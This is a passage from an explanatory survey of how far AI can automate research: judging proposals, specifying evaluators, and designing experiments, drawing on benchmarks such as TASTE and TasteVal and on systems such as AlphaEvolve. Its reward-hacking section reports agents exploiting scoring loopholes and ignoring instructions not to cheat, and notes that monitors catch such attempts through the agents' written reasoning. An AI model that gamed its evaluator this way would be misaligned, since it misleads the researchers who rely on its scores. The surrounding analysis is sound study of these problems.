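For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which one strongly confident researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart, with no proposal appearing in more than ten pairs. They estimated human accuracy at 77 per cent, which is how often scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with that person put the two proposals in the same order. A stricter measure, which uses only the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, gives 83 per cent. Both figures apply to clear cases, and the same people hardly agreed on ordinary pairs.

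Anthropic's Fable 5, the best of 19 models, matched the researchers' preferences 60 per cent of the time. The others scored between 41 and 59 per cent, which may be no better than the 50 per cent expected by chance. Each score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the ranking is weak evidence of which models are better.

The next table shows what these accuracies would mean for a laboratory making twenty choices, each between two proposals. The last column is for a laboratory that compares eight proposals in a knockout, where the best one must win three comparisons in a row.

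| Accuracy | Right choices out of 20 | Chance that the best of eight wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% (guessing) | 10 | 13% |
| 60% (best model) | 12 | 22% |
| 77% (researchers) | about 15 | 46% |

On average, the best model gets two more choices right than guessing would, and the researchers get about three more than the model. If each project takes two people four months, three more wrong choices mean 24 person-months spent on weaker proposals. The laboratory would also struggle to tell how good its model was, because guessing gets at least 12 out of 20 right about a quarter of the time, so a score of 12 would not show that the model had any judgement.

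Some of Fable 5's errors arose because, when two proposals answered the same question, it tended to favour the more direct answer, although it had been instructed to ignore directness. It was right on only 31 per cent of those pairs, compared with 69 per cent of pairs from different questions. There were only 18 same-question pairs, but hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on them by an average of 17 percentage points.

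Baig and colleagues also asked those five models which proposal in each pair was more important, which was more feasible and which was newer. The models' novelty ratings correlated moderately with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51) but had little to do with the models' own choices. The models mostly chose the proposals they rated as more important, and those ratings barely matched the researchers' preferences. So the models could detect a quality that researchers value but gave it almost no weight, which seems easier to correct than a failure to detect it.

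For every 15 proposals, a researcher had 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes with a partner, or ten minutes per proposal, to judge projects that would each occupy two people for four months. The models judged from summaries of a few hundred words and had no partner to point out their misreadings. The result compares single models with researchers who had talked to a colleague, and it may understate what either could do with a week and access to the literature. Extra reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48 per cent at its lowest reasoning setting, but it did not reliably help the other models.

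A more serious limitation is that the labels are the ten researchers' preferences, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which turned out better. A model that predicted results better than the researchers did would still lose marks wherever it disagreed with them.

In a more realistic test in December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two model-written proposals in an actual selection round for the fellowship without telling the selectors. One came last and the other 37th out of 74, and nobody noticed that a model had written them. Two proposals are too few to generalize from, and people had picked these two from 40 that the model produced.

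### Learning taste from citations and journals

Expert opinions are expensive to collect, but citations are plentiful. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations to train a model called Scientific Judge. From 2.1 million papers, they assembled 720,341 pairs in which both papers came from the same field and period but one had far more citations. The model reads both titles and abstracts, writes out its reasoning and predicts which paper has more citations. They trained it with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong answer 0.

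The best version was right on 82.7 per cent of 1,000 new pairs, up from 69.7 per cent before training. This brought a fairly small model to about the level of GPT-5.4 Thinking, a leading general-purpose model that scored 81.6 per cent without this training. These scores are not comparable with those on TASTE because Tong and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and counted an answer only if it was right both times, so random guessing would score about 25 per cent.

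The skill carried over to new material. The judge scored 83.1 per cent on papers from 2025, after its training data ended, and 88.5 per cent at predicting which of two machine-learning conference submissions had received better reviews. Versions trained only on computer science also improved in physics and mathematics. Much of the gain remained when both papers in a pair were linked to the same professor, so the model had learned more than which research groups are famous.

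Tong and colleagues then used the judge to train a second model to propose ideas. This model wrote several ideas for following up the same paper, the judge compared each with all the others, and ideas that won more comparisons received more reward. A panel of three leading language models chose the trained model's ideas over those of its untrained version 81.5 per cent of the time. As Tong and colleagues acknowledge, nobody carried out the ideas, so the result shows only that other language models choose them more often.

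Citations are a poor measure of importance. They accumulate over years, and some influential papers get few at first. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object that citations also reflect a journal's prestige and the authors' connections. Two other weaknesses of the judge matter more for choosing problems. Abstracts usually report what a project found, so the judge is partly grading results that do not yet exist when someone picks a problem. Its training pairs also leave out projects that never became papers, which are the ones a researcher most needs to avoid.

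Gong and colleagues cut social-science papers down to the research question and the theory, removing the methods and results. They then trained models to predict which of four tiers of journal had published each paper. On 120 management papers, where random guessing would score 25 per cent, their best single model scored 59.2 per cent. A majority vote of journal editors and board members scored 41.6 per cent, and 11 leading models without the training averaged 31.1 per cent. This is an imperfect test of judging ideas, because journals' decisions also depend on how well a study was done, which the shortened text did not show. Still, a small model trained on only about 4,500 examples predicted those decisions better than the editors and board members did. AI companies could presumably train models in the same way on records of their own past projects, including the failures.

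SnyderBench tests the choice of question separately from the design of the study in political science. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) had 19 models propose studies of American politics, which doctoral students and language models compared with condensed versions of highly cited papers by the political economist James Snyder. The graders generally preferred the study designs of models released in 2026 to Snyder's, but mostly thought his questions were more valuable. But the students did not consistently agree about which questions were better, and Hall and Myers doubt that a model could show superior judgement by such a standard.

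Experts disagreed widely about written proposals in TASTE, SnyderBench and the management study, which complicates the claim that research taste will be the scarce skill. Some of the experts may well have judged better than others, but a laboratory could only tell which ones by seeing how the projects turned out.

### Why a poor choice shows so late

An idea's chance of success is easier to study than its importance, because someone can carry out the idea and see whether it works. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes models trained on 11,488 pairs of ideas to predict which idea in a pair will do better on a benchmark. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) examines whether better forecasts of this kind help in choosing experiments to run on a fixed budget. Good forecasts would let a laboratory drop weak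 ideas before paying to test them, but only where a benchmark can measure success.

Experts can badly misjudge research ideas before any experiment is run. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea about language models to carry out. Each spent 103 hours on average. A system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had produced 24 of the ideas, and human experts had written the other 19. Expert reviewers had scored the ideas beforehand without knowing their source, and a similar group scored the finished projects. The table shows the average scores out of 10.

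| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Excitement, human ideas | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Excitement, model ideas | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Overall, human ideas | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Overall, model ideas | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Reviewers rated the model's ideas above the human ideas before the projects were carried out, but below them afterward. With so few projects, the final gap could be chance, but the model's ideas dropped more than the human ideas did, by too much to be chance. Beforehand, reviewers often assumed that the method would work. Once they had results, they could see whether it did, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. The model's proposals were also less practical. Six of them called for human raters, whom the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving those six out did not change the conclusion.

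Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and the ideas were only about new ways to word requests to language models, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026. The warning about early judgements applies more widely, because on most measures the scores Si and colleagues collected before the work correlated only weakly with the scores afterwards.

A poor choice of problem shows up as a gain too small to use, or as a clear result that nobody builds on, rather than as an error message. In the arithmetic project, the researcher would see a disappointing gain only after using most of her 400 GPU-hours. Even then she could not be sure she had chosen badly, since an idea with a 40 per cent chance of working fails more often than not. She would also not have enough computing power left to test whether writing out the intermediate steps would have done better.

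Faster execution removes part of the delay. If agents could do in a day what took Si's researchers about 100 hours, a team could try two ideas instead of choosing between them, provided it had enough computing power for both. It would find out much sooner which one worked, but not necessarily which one mattered, since that can depend on whether the gain survives in a much larger model or whether other researchers find a use for the result.

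## Specifying the goal and the measure of success

Once a researcher has chosen a problem, she has to say what would count as solving it. If the goal is only to "make the model better at arithmetic", two colleagues could disagree about whether a given model had met it. A specification states the goal precisely enough to settle that disagreement. When a machine does the work, the specification usually includes an evaluator, which is a program, test or rubric that scores each attempt. The machine uses these scores to track whether it is improving.

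Many people expect humans to keep doing this step however good AI becomes. Their argument comes from software engineering, where it predates AI coding tools by decades.

### The argument from software engineering

Fred Brooks, who had led the development of a large IBM operating system, distinguished two kinds of difficulty in software in his 1986 essay "No Silver Bullet". The essential difficulty is working out the design, while accidental difficulties include tasks such as expressing that design in a programming language. Better tools mainly reduce the accidental difficulties. Brooks thought the hardest single task was deciding precisely what to build, and that clients could not completely specify a modern program until they had tried some versions of it. He therefore recommended building prototypes and revising the requirements as clients reacted to them.

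In the late 1970s the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra attacked the hope that people would one day program in ordinary language. He argued that formal notation is a convenience, not a burden, because its simple rules exclude a lot of nonsense that people write in ordinary language without noticing. On this view, a machine that accepted plain English would still need exact instructions, but its users would have to write them without formal notation, their best tool for being exact.

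Peter Naur's "Programming as Theory Building" (1985) attributes the difficulty to knowledge that documents cannot fully convey. Naur, a Danish computer scientist, held that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of how the program fits the part of the world it deals with. He described a team that took over another team's compiler, had its full documentation, and still proposed extensions that would have ruined its design.

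*The Age of Auto Research, and Other Certainties*, a blog essay, applies the argument to research. It grants that automated systems are powerful once someone has defined the problem, the objective and the criteria. But many important problems begin as a vague unease, with no name or benchmark, and make no progress unless a researcher notices them and keeps working on them. The essay concludes that knowing what to do becomes more valuable as the work itself gets easier.

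These writers support three different claims:

- Purposes have to come from someone.
- People find out the details of a purpose only while building.
- Machines cannot fill in those details themselves.

Specifying the goal and the measure of success remains a large human job only if machines cannot fill in the details. If they can, a person might state a purpose in one sentence and leave the machine to work out the rest as it goes.

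### What people supplied in three research systems

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, improves computer programs by trial and selection. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a division of labour in which the human defines "What?" and the system works out "How?". The user provides a starting program, which may be crude as long as it runs, marks the parts that the system may change, and supplies an evaluator that scores programs. AlphaEvolve then repeatedly shows earlier programs and their scores to language models, asks them for changes, runs each changed program through the evaluator, and stores the result for later rounds.

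An evaluator for a mathematical problem can be very short. If the goal is to find the largest network with some property, the evaluator runs the candidate program, checks that the resulting network has the property, and returns the network's size as the score. Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75 per cent and beat it on about 20 per cent.

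It also found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best method known for the previous 56 years. The evaluator rounded the numbers in each candidate to the nearest whole or half number before checking it. Someone had to realise that, without this step, tiny numerical errors could make a wrong method look correct. Novikov and colleagues also acknowledge that the system can't handle tasks that need experiments by hand, because it relies on automatic scoring.

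In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, released a much smaller system called *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026). It has three important files. The first prepares the data and contains the evaluator, and nobody changes it. The second defines and trains a small language model, and a coding agent edits it. The human writes the third, a set of instructions in plain language. The agent tries to reduce the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text. Each training run lasts five minutes, so about 100 fit in a night, and the agent keeps a change only if the number of bits falls.

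Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together made the training of a somewhat larger model 11 per cent faster. Critics pointed out that companies had used similar automated searches, known as AutoML, for years. AutoML systems mostly try random or evolutionary variations, whereas Karpathy's agent can read papers, form hypotheses and write any code. In both cases, though, a person chooses the score used to judge the results.

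Karpathy concluded that agents can work this way on any measure that is reasonably quick to evaluate, or that has a quick substitute. The five-minute limit provides such a substitute and is part of the specification, so the agent would discard a change that slows early learning but gives better results after a day of training.

Anthropic gave its agents the most freedom of the three. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on the open AI safety problem of how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

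The score is the share of a performance gap that a method recovers. Suppose the weak teacher gets 60 per cent of questions right, and the strong model would get 80 per cent if it trained on correct answers. A method that brings the strong model to 70 per cent recovers half the gap and scores 0.5. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of agent time at a cost of about $18,000.

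| System | What people supplied | What the machines did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaEvolve | A starting program and an evaluator | Proposed changes to the program and tested them |
| autoresearch | An instruction file, fixed data and one number to improve | Chose, ran and judged short training experiments |
| Weak-to-strong agents | The problem, the models and data, the scoring method, and a vague starting direction for each agent | Proposed hypotheses, designed and ran experiments, and shared findings |

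Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that without the starting directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost triple the human score. More detailed guidance made the results worse. When people prescribed a fixed sequence of steps, the agents stopped running small tests of an idea before committing to a full experiment.

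The comparison with the two researchers somewhat overstates how well the agents did. The agents could submit as many answers as they liked to the scoring server, so they were partly tuning their methods to the test. Wen and colleagues therefore tried the best method on new material, where it scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code.

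Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes this method as the agents' most effective, but the full report calls it one of the best and gives its earlier score as 0.78. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the method that scored 0.97. Wen and colleagues suspect that a crude way of reading the large model's preferences explains the result, but they also warn that the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data used to develop them.

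That warning is about the specification. Anthropic presumably wanted a method that would work on its own large models, but the agents did very well on a score that measured success on one pair of small models and one kind of data.

A later experiment suggests that a broader measure helps. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small models, and measured each kind on three to five benchmarks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the result did not generalise.

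In the same experiment, people no longer needed to supply a direction. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers and started 30 runs from them. Those runs did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own directions. But people still chose the benchmarks, and before accepting one they read roughly 25 of its questions and 25 model responses.

### Turning a wish into a scored task

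The arithmetic project shows why writing the measure takes work. Suppose the researcher wants a model that is better at arithmetic, and she wants to hand the whole project to an agent. In her first version of the task, the agent may change the training program and the order of the training data, and may use 40 GPU-hours per run. The score is the share of 1,000 test problems that the trained model gets right.

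Suppose also that 600 of the test problems follow a few standard patterns common in the practice data, and the other 400 do not. The agent finds a training method that drills those patterns.

| | Patterned problems (600) | Other problems (400) | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 360 right (60%) | 210 right (52.5%) | 57% |
| After | 540 right (90%) | 200 right (50%) | 74% |

The score has risen by 17 points, but the model has become slightly worse at problems it cannot solve by recognising a pattern. The agent broke no rules. The researcher wanted general skill, but the test she wrote mostly measured something narrower.

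She can close this loophole by scoring the two groups separately and counting only the lower score. The agent's method then lowers the score from 52.5 to 50, so the agent discards it. Chen and colleagues similarly combined their benchmarks with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if even one benchmark shows no improvement.

She also holds back a set of unfamiliar problems whose results the agent never sees, in case it tunes its method to the visible test. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, likewise recommends validating on separate data when the task is to improve a machine-learning system. Identical training runs in her project differ by about a point, so the best of 20 would beat the average by nearly two points through luck alone. She therefore decides to count the average of three fresh runs.

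She also realises that she would not accept a model that became good at arithmetic but bad at reading, so she adds a rule that its score on a reading test may not fall by more than one point. This rule is hard to enforce, because measuring a score near 50 per cent to within a point either way takes about 10,000 questions.

Chen and colleagues had the same difficulty. They rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their test of instruction following had only 200 questions, so it could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods passed, even though scores on that test fell for every one of them, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Any one of these drops could be chance, but ten out of ten probably is not. In improving the models' behaviour, the methods may have weakened an ability that the specification was supposed to protect.

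The researcher's final task is much longer than her wish:

| Part of the task | First version | Tightened version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score | Share of 1,000 problems right | The lower of two scores, for patterned and other problems |
| Luck | One run | Average of three fresh runs |
| Tuning to the test | No protection | A hidden set of unfamiliar problems, scored at the end |
| Side effects | Not mentioned | Reading may fall by at most one point, on a test large enough to show it |
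| Cost | 40 GPU-hours a run | The same for each run, so 120 GPU-hours for each idea |

The last row shows that a better specification can also take more compute per idea. With her remaining 160 GPU-hours, she could have tried four ideas under the first version but can try only one under the tightened version.

### Reward hacking as a failure of specification

Reward hacking is when a system raises its score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months and found that reward hacking happened often. One mathematician recalled that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". Reward hacking can be hard to notice because a score that shoots up looks like success, so people may celebrate instead of investigating as they would if the score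 stopped rising.

Careful preparation helps but does not prevent every shortcut. Wen and colleagues had worked hard to remove patterns that would let agents guess the answers, but on the mathematics data, an agent still noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it could ignore the weak teacher. None of the researchers had predicted the shortcuts their agents found, and when they patched the environment, the agents found others. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries.

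All this fits the view that reward hacking is a failure of specification, in which the agent follows a score that differs from the goal. But agents sometimes cheat even when they have evidently understood the goal. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes agents that ignore instructions not to cheat, even while referring to those instructions in their written reasoning. Stating the goal more clearly would not help much in such cases, because the agent already has the information. A human colleague who noticed a flaw in the rubric would normally report it.

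Researchers therefore do some of the work of specifying only because present agents exploit gaps that a cooperative person would leave alone. A researcher would need fewer rules if she could trust the agent to act on what she obviously meant. Developers may be able to train agents to do this, and researchers would then have less need for airtight specifications even if they got no better at writing them.

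In the later experiment, the agents knew the rules and monitors inspected their code before it ran. Anthropic still found cheating attempts in 39 of about 1,600 records of the agents' work (2.4 per cent). Only one attempt reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none was among the methods the researchers reported.

Because these projects involve many attempts, a rate of 2.4 per cent works out at about four cases for each of the ten kinds of misbehaviour, so anyone who runs a project of this size should expect some cheating. The true rate may be higher, since the count includes only what another copy of Claude detected. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most cases, because the agents' bad intentions still tend to appear in their written reasoning, but it warns that this might not hold for future models.

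### Finding the details during the work

Brooks's point about clients also applies to research. The 11 mathematicians in the AlphaEvolve study created more than 2,300 experiments, an average of over 200 each, and rarely ran just one on a problem. A typical user started with short runs, looked at the results, changed the task and restarted, and only later started runs lasting several days. Bäuerle and colleagues call this "intentmaking", because people were working out what they wanted as well as how to say it.

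In one exchange, a mathematician wanted to cut every edge of a geometric object with as few planes as possible. Counting whole planes did not show whether the system was getting close, so nearly every attempt looked equally bad. The mathematician asked about partial scores and thought the natural one would reward cutting most of the edges, but warned that cutting 99 per cent is a very different problem from cutting all of them. A member of the AlphaEvolve team then proposed a score that allowed missed edges but penalised them heavily. Neither the original question nor general knowledge of scoring would have been enough to produce this score.

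This trial and error teaches people about both the problem and the tool. AlphaEvolve's in-house experts learned, for example, that it packed spheres better when they asked it to improve a time-limited search for an arrangement than when they asked for the arrangement directly. Lessons about the tool are easy to pass on. The developers wrote them into the instructions of an AI assistant, which now suggests them to new users. The study cannot show how much of the effort went into learning about the problem and how much into learning about the tool, and the people who ran it also built the system.

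Finding the details that emerge during the work may not require a human. Clients learned what they wanted by looking at prototypes that programmers built. An agent that both runs the experiments and inspects the results could also notice that the score gives no useful signal or rewards the wrong thing.

### Whether machines can fill in the details

Machines already fill in many details of the specification. From a short description, the AlphaEvolve assistant drafts the problem statement, the starting program and the evaluator, and another agent checks the draft for known kinds of loophole. Mathematicians who seldom write code could set up experiments this way. One deliberately gave the assistant little detail, expecting that correcting its draft would be easier than working out the details first. The drafts were not always right the first time, and loopholes still appeared during the runs.

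Dijkstra's objection is somewhat weaker as a result. Ordinary language is still ambiguous, but the person no longer has to remove all the ambiguity in advance. The machine turns a loose request into exact code, and the person checks an example of what the code does and corrects it. The evaluator is still a formal text, as Dijkstra would have wanted, though a machine may have written it.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers can give Claude an underspecified problem and supply only the goal. In the company's data, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 per cent in May 2026. A version of Claude judged these sessions and counted one as successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction.

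Anthropic gives the example of a routine upgrade that had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Given little more than some text and access to the computers, Claude isolated the setting responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. The engineer had not said how to solve the problem, but it was clear that a solution had to stop the crashes. This is good evidence that people need not specify methods, but weaker evidence about research goals such as "understand why sorted data helps", where someone has to decide what an adequate answer would be. Anthropic reports that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement in choosing goals. Sherburn's TasteVal bears on this more directly, since it includes runs that withhold the measure of success from the agent.

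The hardest cases have no test to start from. Chen and colleagues point out that some kinds of misbehaviour have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Agents that work by raising a score then have no score to raise. *The Age of Auto Research, and Other Certainties* describes this situation, in which the case for having humans specify the goal and the measure of success is currently strongest.

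A company might keep people in charge of the evaluator even if its agents wrote better tests than its staff. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay reviewing self-improving systems, argues that a self-improvement loop is only as trustworthy as its evaluator, and that a system should never be able to edit its own evaluator. But this rule requires only that the evaluator be independent of the agent it scores, so another AI system could write the tests if people had good grounds to trust it.

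### How much work a purpose takes

People may always have to supply the purpose of research, however capable AI becomes. Even a company whose machines did all of the research would be pursuing an aim that its owners, customers or government had given it. But setting that aim could take almost no time, far too little to occupy a laboratory full of researchers. A board could tell its systems to make the next model more useful to customers without making it less safe, and revise that instruction once a year.

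Specifying a goal takes so much work today because people have to turn a sentence like that into an evaluator that can score an experiment. They have to choose tests, anticipate loopholes and decide which losses they will accept. Wen and colleagues expect designing evaluations to replace proposing and carrying out ideas as the main bottleneck in alignment research, the part of AI safety concerned with making systems act as people intend. This supports the view that specifying is a scarce skill now. How long it stays scarce depends on how quickly machines learn to write and repair evaluators, and the AlphaEvolve assistant already does part of that job.

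Some of the remaining choices are matters of preference. Experiments can't determine how much reading ability the researcher should give up for four more points in arithmetic, but she can decide in a minute once someone points out the trade-off. If an agent noticed such conflicts and asked her about them, she would still make the decision, but the agent would handle most of the other work involved.

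A good measure can also reduce the need for taste elsewhere in the project. Wen and colleagues think it debatable whether their agents needed research taste or only a wide variety of ideas, since experiments took few resources and the agents could try many directions and keep what worked. That strategy depends on a score that separates good ideas from bad ones. Someone still has to recognise which result would matter, which takes much the same judgement as choosing the problem. In projects with a reliable score that is easy to compute, taste may therefore matter less for choosing among ideas and more for deciding what the score should reward.

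## Designing experiments and deciding what to try next

Once she has a goal and a measure, the researcher works in a loop. She holds a hypothesis, picks an experiment, reads the result, and decides whether to continue, change direction or stop. An experiment is useful to the extent that its result could change what she does next. Statisticians call this the value of information and calculate it by comparing the best decision she could make after seeing the result with the best one she could make now.

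In the arithmetic project, six runs showed a four-point gain from sorted data. The gain could come from the easy-to-hard ordering or from the model having seen the hardest problems most recently, and the researcher thinks the two are equally likely. Suppose that adopting sorted data for the large model takes 5,000 GPU-hours of preparation and trial runs. It saves 12,000 GPU-hours of later training if the ordering is responsible, and nothing if recency is. Recommending it now would save the company a net 1,000 GPU-hours on average.

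She could first train one model on shuffled data, holding back only the hardest problems until the end, which takes 40 GPU-hours. Suppose this run points to the right explanation 95 per cent of the time. Half the time the result will support the ordering explanation, and adopting sorted data will then be worth 6,400 GPU-hours on average. Otherwise she will drop the idea and lose nothing. The overall average is 3,200 GPU-hours, 2,200 more than she gets by deciding now.

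| Experiment | GPU-hours | Gain over deciding now | Gain per GPU-hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four more runs of the original comparison | 160 | About 0 | About 0 |
| One run with the hardest problems held back | 40 | 2,200 | 55 |
| Three further runs of that kind | 120 | At most 300 | At most 2.5 |

Repeating the original comparison would not change her recommendation. Complete certainty would be worth only 2,500 more than deciding now, and the first run would supply most of that value, so the three further runs would add little. She should do one run, look at the result, and probably stop.

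Researchers rarely have numbers like these, so they rely on experimental taste, a sense from earlier experiments of roughly what the last column would show. Researchers with better taste use less computing power to learn about the same amount. A colleague who did the four repeats before the informative run would know little more after 200 GPU-hours than someone who did the informative run first would know after 40.

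### Measuring taste in GPU-hours

TasteVal, which Sherburn and Oliver Jaffe of P-Zero Research released in October 2026, measures this difference. Most tests of AI research don't separate good choices from good coding. TasteVal does so by dividing the work between two roles. The Researcher, which is either a person or the model under test, describes experiments and interprets the results but never writes code. The Coder is always the same agent, Claude Opus 4.8, and does not know whether it is working for a person or a model. It runs each experiment exactly as described, on a single H100 (a widely used data-centre GPU), and reports the results without suggesting explanations or next steps. If a description leaves out something important, the Coder must send it back instead of filling the gap. Two other models check the messages in both directions to stop the Researcher from dictating code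 and the Coder from giving research advice.

The eight tasks are in areas such as choosing training data, training small language models and making models resist malicious requests. Sherburn and Jaffe keep the details secret so that no future model can train on them, but they published one task that they did not use. In it, the Researcher chooses 500 million tokens (words or parts of words) from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages. The Coder trains a small model on the selection, and the score is how well that model predicts good-quality text in all nine languages. A sensible first experiment gives each language an equal share, with no filtering, as a baseline for later selections.

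Each attempt ends after 40 hours of GPU use or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first. Time spent thinking counts only toward the 120-hour limit. The Researcher sees a score on one set of data, but the final result comes from a hidden set.

For comparison, Sherburn and Jaffe recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to read about the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same budgets and Coder, but without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. The best attempt on each task became the expert baseline.

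The main measure is the compute multiplier, which compares how much GPU time two Researchers need to reach the same score. Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so the comparison uses the final score of the weaker one. For example, if the expert's attempt is weaker and ends after 40 GPU-hours, and the model passes the expert's final score after 20, the model's multiplier is 40/20, or 2x. If the model's attempt is weaker and ends after 40 GPU-hours, and the expert needed only 10 to reach the model's final score, the model's multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25x.

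Each model made six attempts at each task. The overall figure is a geometric mean, so a 2x result on one task and a 0.5x result on another cancel out. Very weak and very strong models need one more step. A direct comparison doesn't count any improvement beyond the expert's final score, so Sherburn and Jaffe compare recent models with Claude Opus 5.0 and convert the result. If Opus 5.0 were 1.5 times as efficient as the experts, a model twice as efficient as Opus 5.0 would score 3x.

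The table shows some of the results. A final score of 1 matches the best expert, and 0 matches a deliberately naive solution.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95 per cent interval | Final score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 | 1.14 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75 to 3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77 to 3.02 | 1.13 |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | | 1.00 |
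| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16 to 0.54 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 reached the experts' level with less than half the GPU time. The comparison is demanding because it sets the model's typical attempt against the best of two or more human attempts. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can differ greatly between them. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra may be better or worse than the experts. Opus 5.5 refused one task, but excluding that task for everyone barely changes its result.

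An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including GPU time. An expert's attempt cost $9,123, about 32 times as much.

### Faster progress without much higher scores

Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3.0 months (interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14 months before that. Final scores have not accelerated in the same way. They have doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023.

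The two trends are compatible because progress on a task usually slows as the easy improvements run out. Suppose an expert's score is 0.90 after 10 GPU-hours, 0.96 after 20 and 1.00 after 40. A model that finishes at 0.90 has a multiplier of 0.25x and one that finishes at 1.00 has a multiplier of 1x, so an 11 per cent higher final score quadruples the multiplier. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the measured multiplier grew about eightfold while the final score rose from 0.70 to 1.14.

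Which trend matters more depends on what a laboratory lacks. If it is short of GPU time and already knows roughly how good a result it can get, reaching that result in half the time is very valuable. The slower trend is the better guide for a laboratory that needs a result no expert has achieved.

Political scientists have seen a similar jump at about the same time. In SnyderBench, graders preferred GPT-4's study designs to the published ones only 9 per cent of the time. Hall and Myers describe a sudden change with the models released from January 2026, which had learned to look for natural experiments. This evidence is weaker than TasteVal's scores because it consists of opinions about designs that nobody carried out. But the similar pattern makes it less likely that the acceleration is peculiar to eight machine-learning tasks.

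Some of the improvement comes from thinking longer. Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting and 1.29 at its highest. Sherburn and Jaffe also tried a version that had to keep working during an experiment until it had written 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. It often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing a result and listed in advance what would make it abandon a run, both habits that supervisors try to teach students. On the six tasks used to compare them, this version was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary one at the highest setting, but the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the gain could be chance.

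### What the models did badly

Sherburn and Jaffe had a model sort 540 of the machine-made solutions by how new they were. "Tuned" solutions followed an existing recipe, "composed" ones combined published parts, and "modified" ones changed the structure of at least one part. The fourth category, "invented", was for solutions containing a part that did not exist in the literature. There were none among the 540 solutions or among about 1,600 other experiments from the most efficient attempts, including failed ones.

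The experts did not invent anything either. Of their solutions, 20 per cent were tuned, 72 per cent composed and 8 per cent modified. So the lack of invention does not distinguish the models from people. It shows that a good score on these tasks requires skilful adaptation, but not whether models could produce a new idea when a problem needs one. If progress in AI depends on such ideas only every few years, as Anthropic argues, an inability to produce them would slow the work less than it might seem.

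People and machines differed more clearly in how they handled chance. In the transcripts that Sherburn and Jaffe reviewed, the strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point.

In the arithmetic project, scores from identical runs have a standard deviation of about one point, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.4. A change that does nothing will look better half the time, and more than a point better about a quarter of the time. An agent that keeps whatever scores higher will therefore collect useless changes while reporting steady progress. Nobody will notice until someone trains the final version again from a new starting point and part of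 the gain disappears. TasteVal's scoring has little noise by design, so this habit probably hurts an agent less there than it would in ordinary research.

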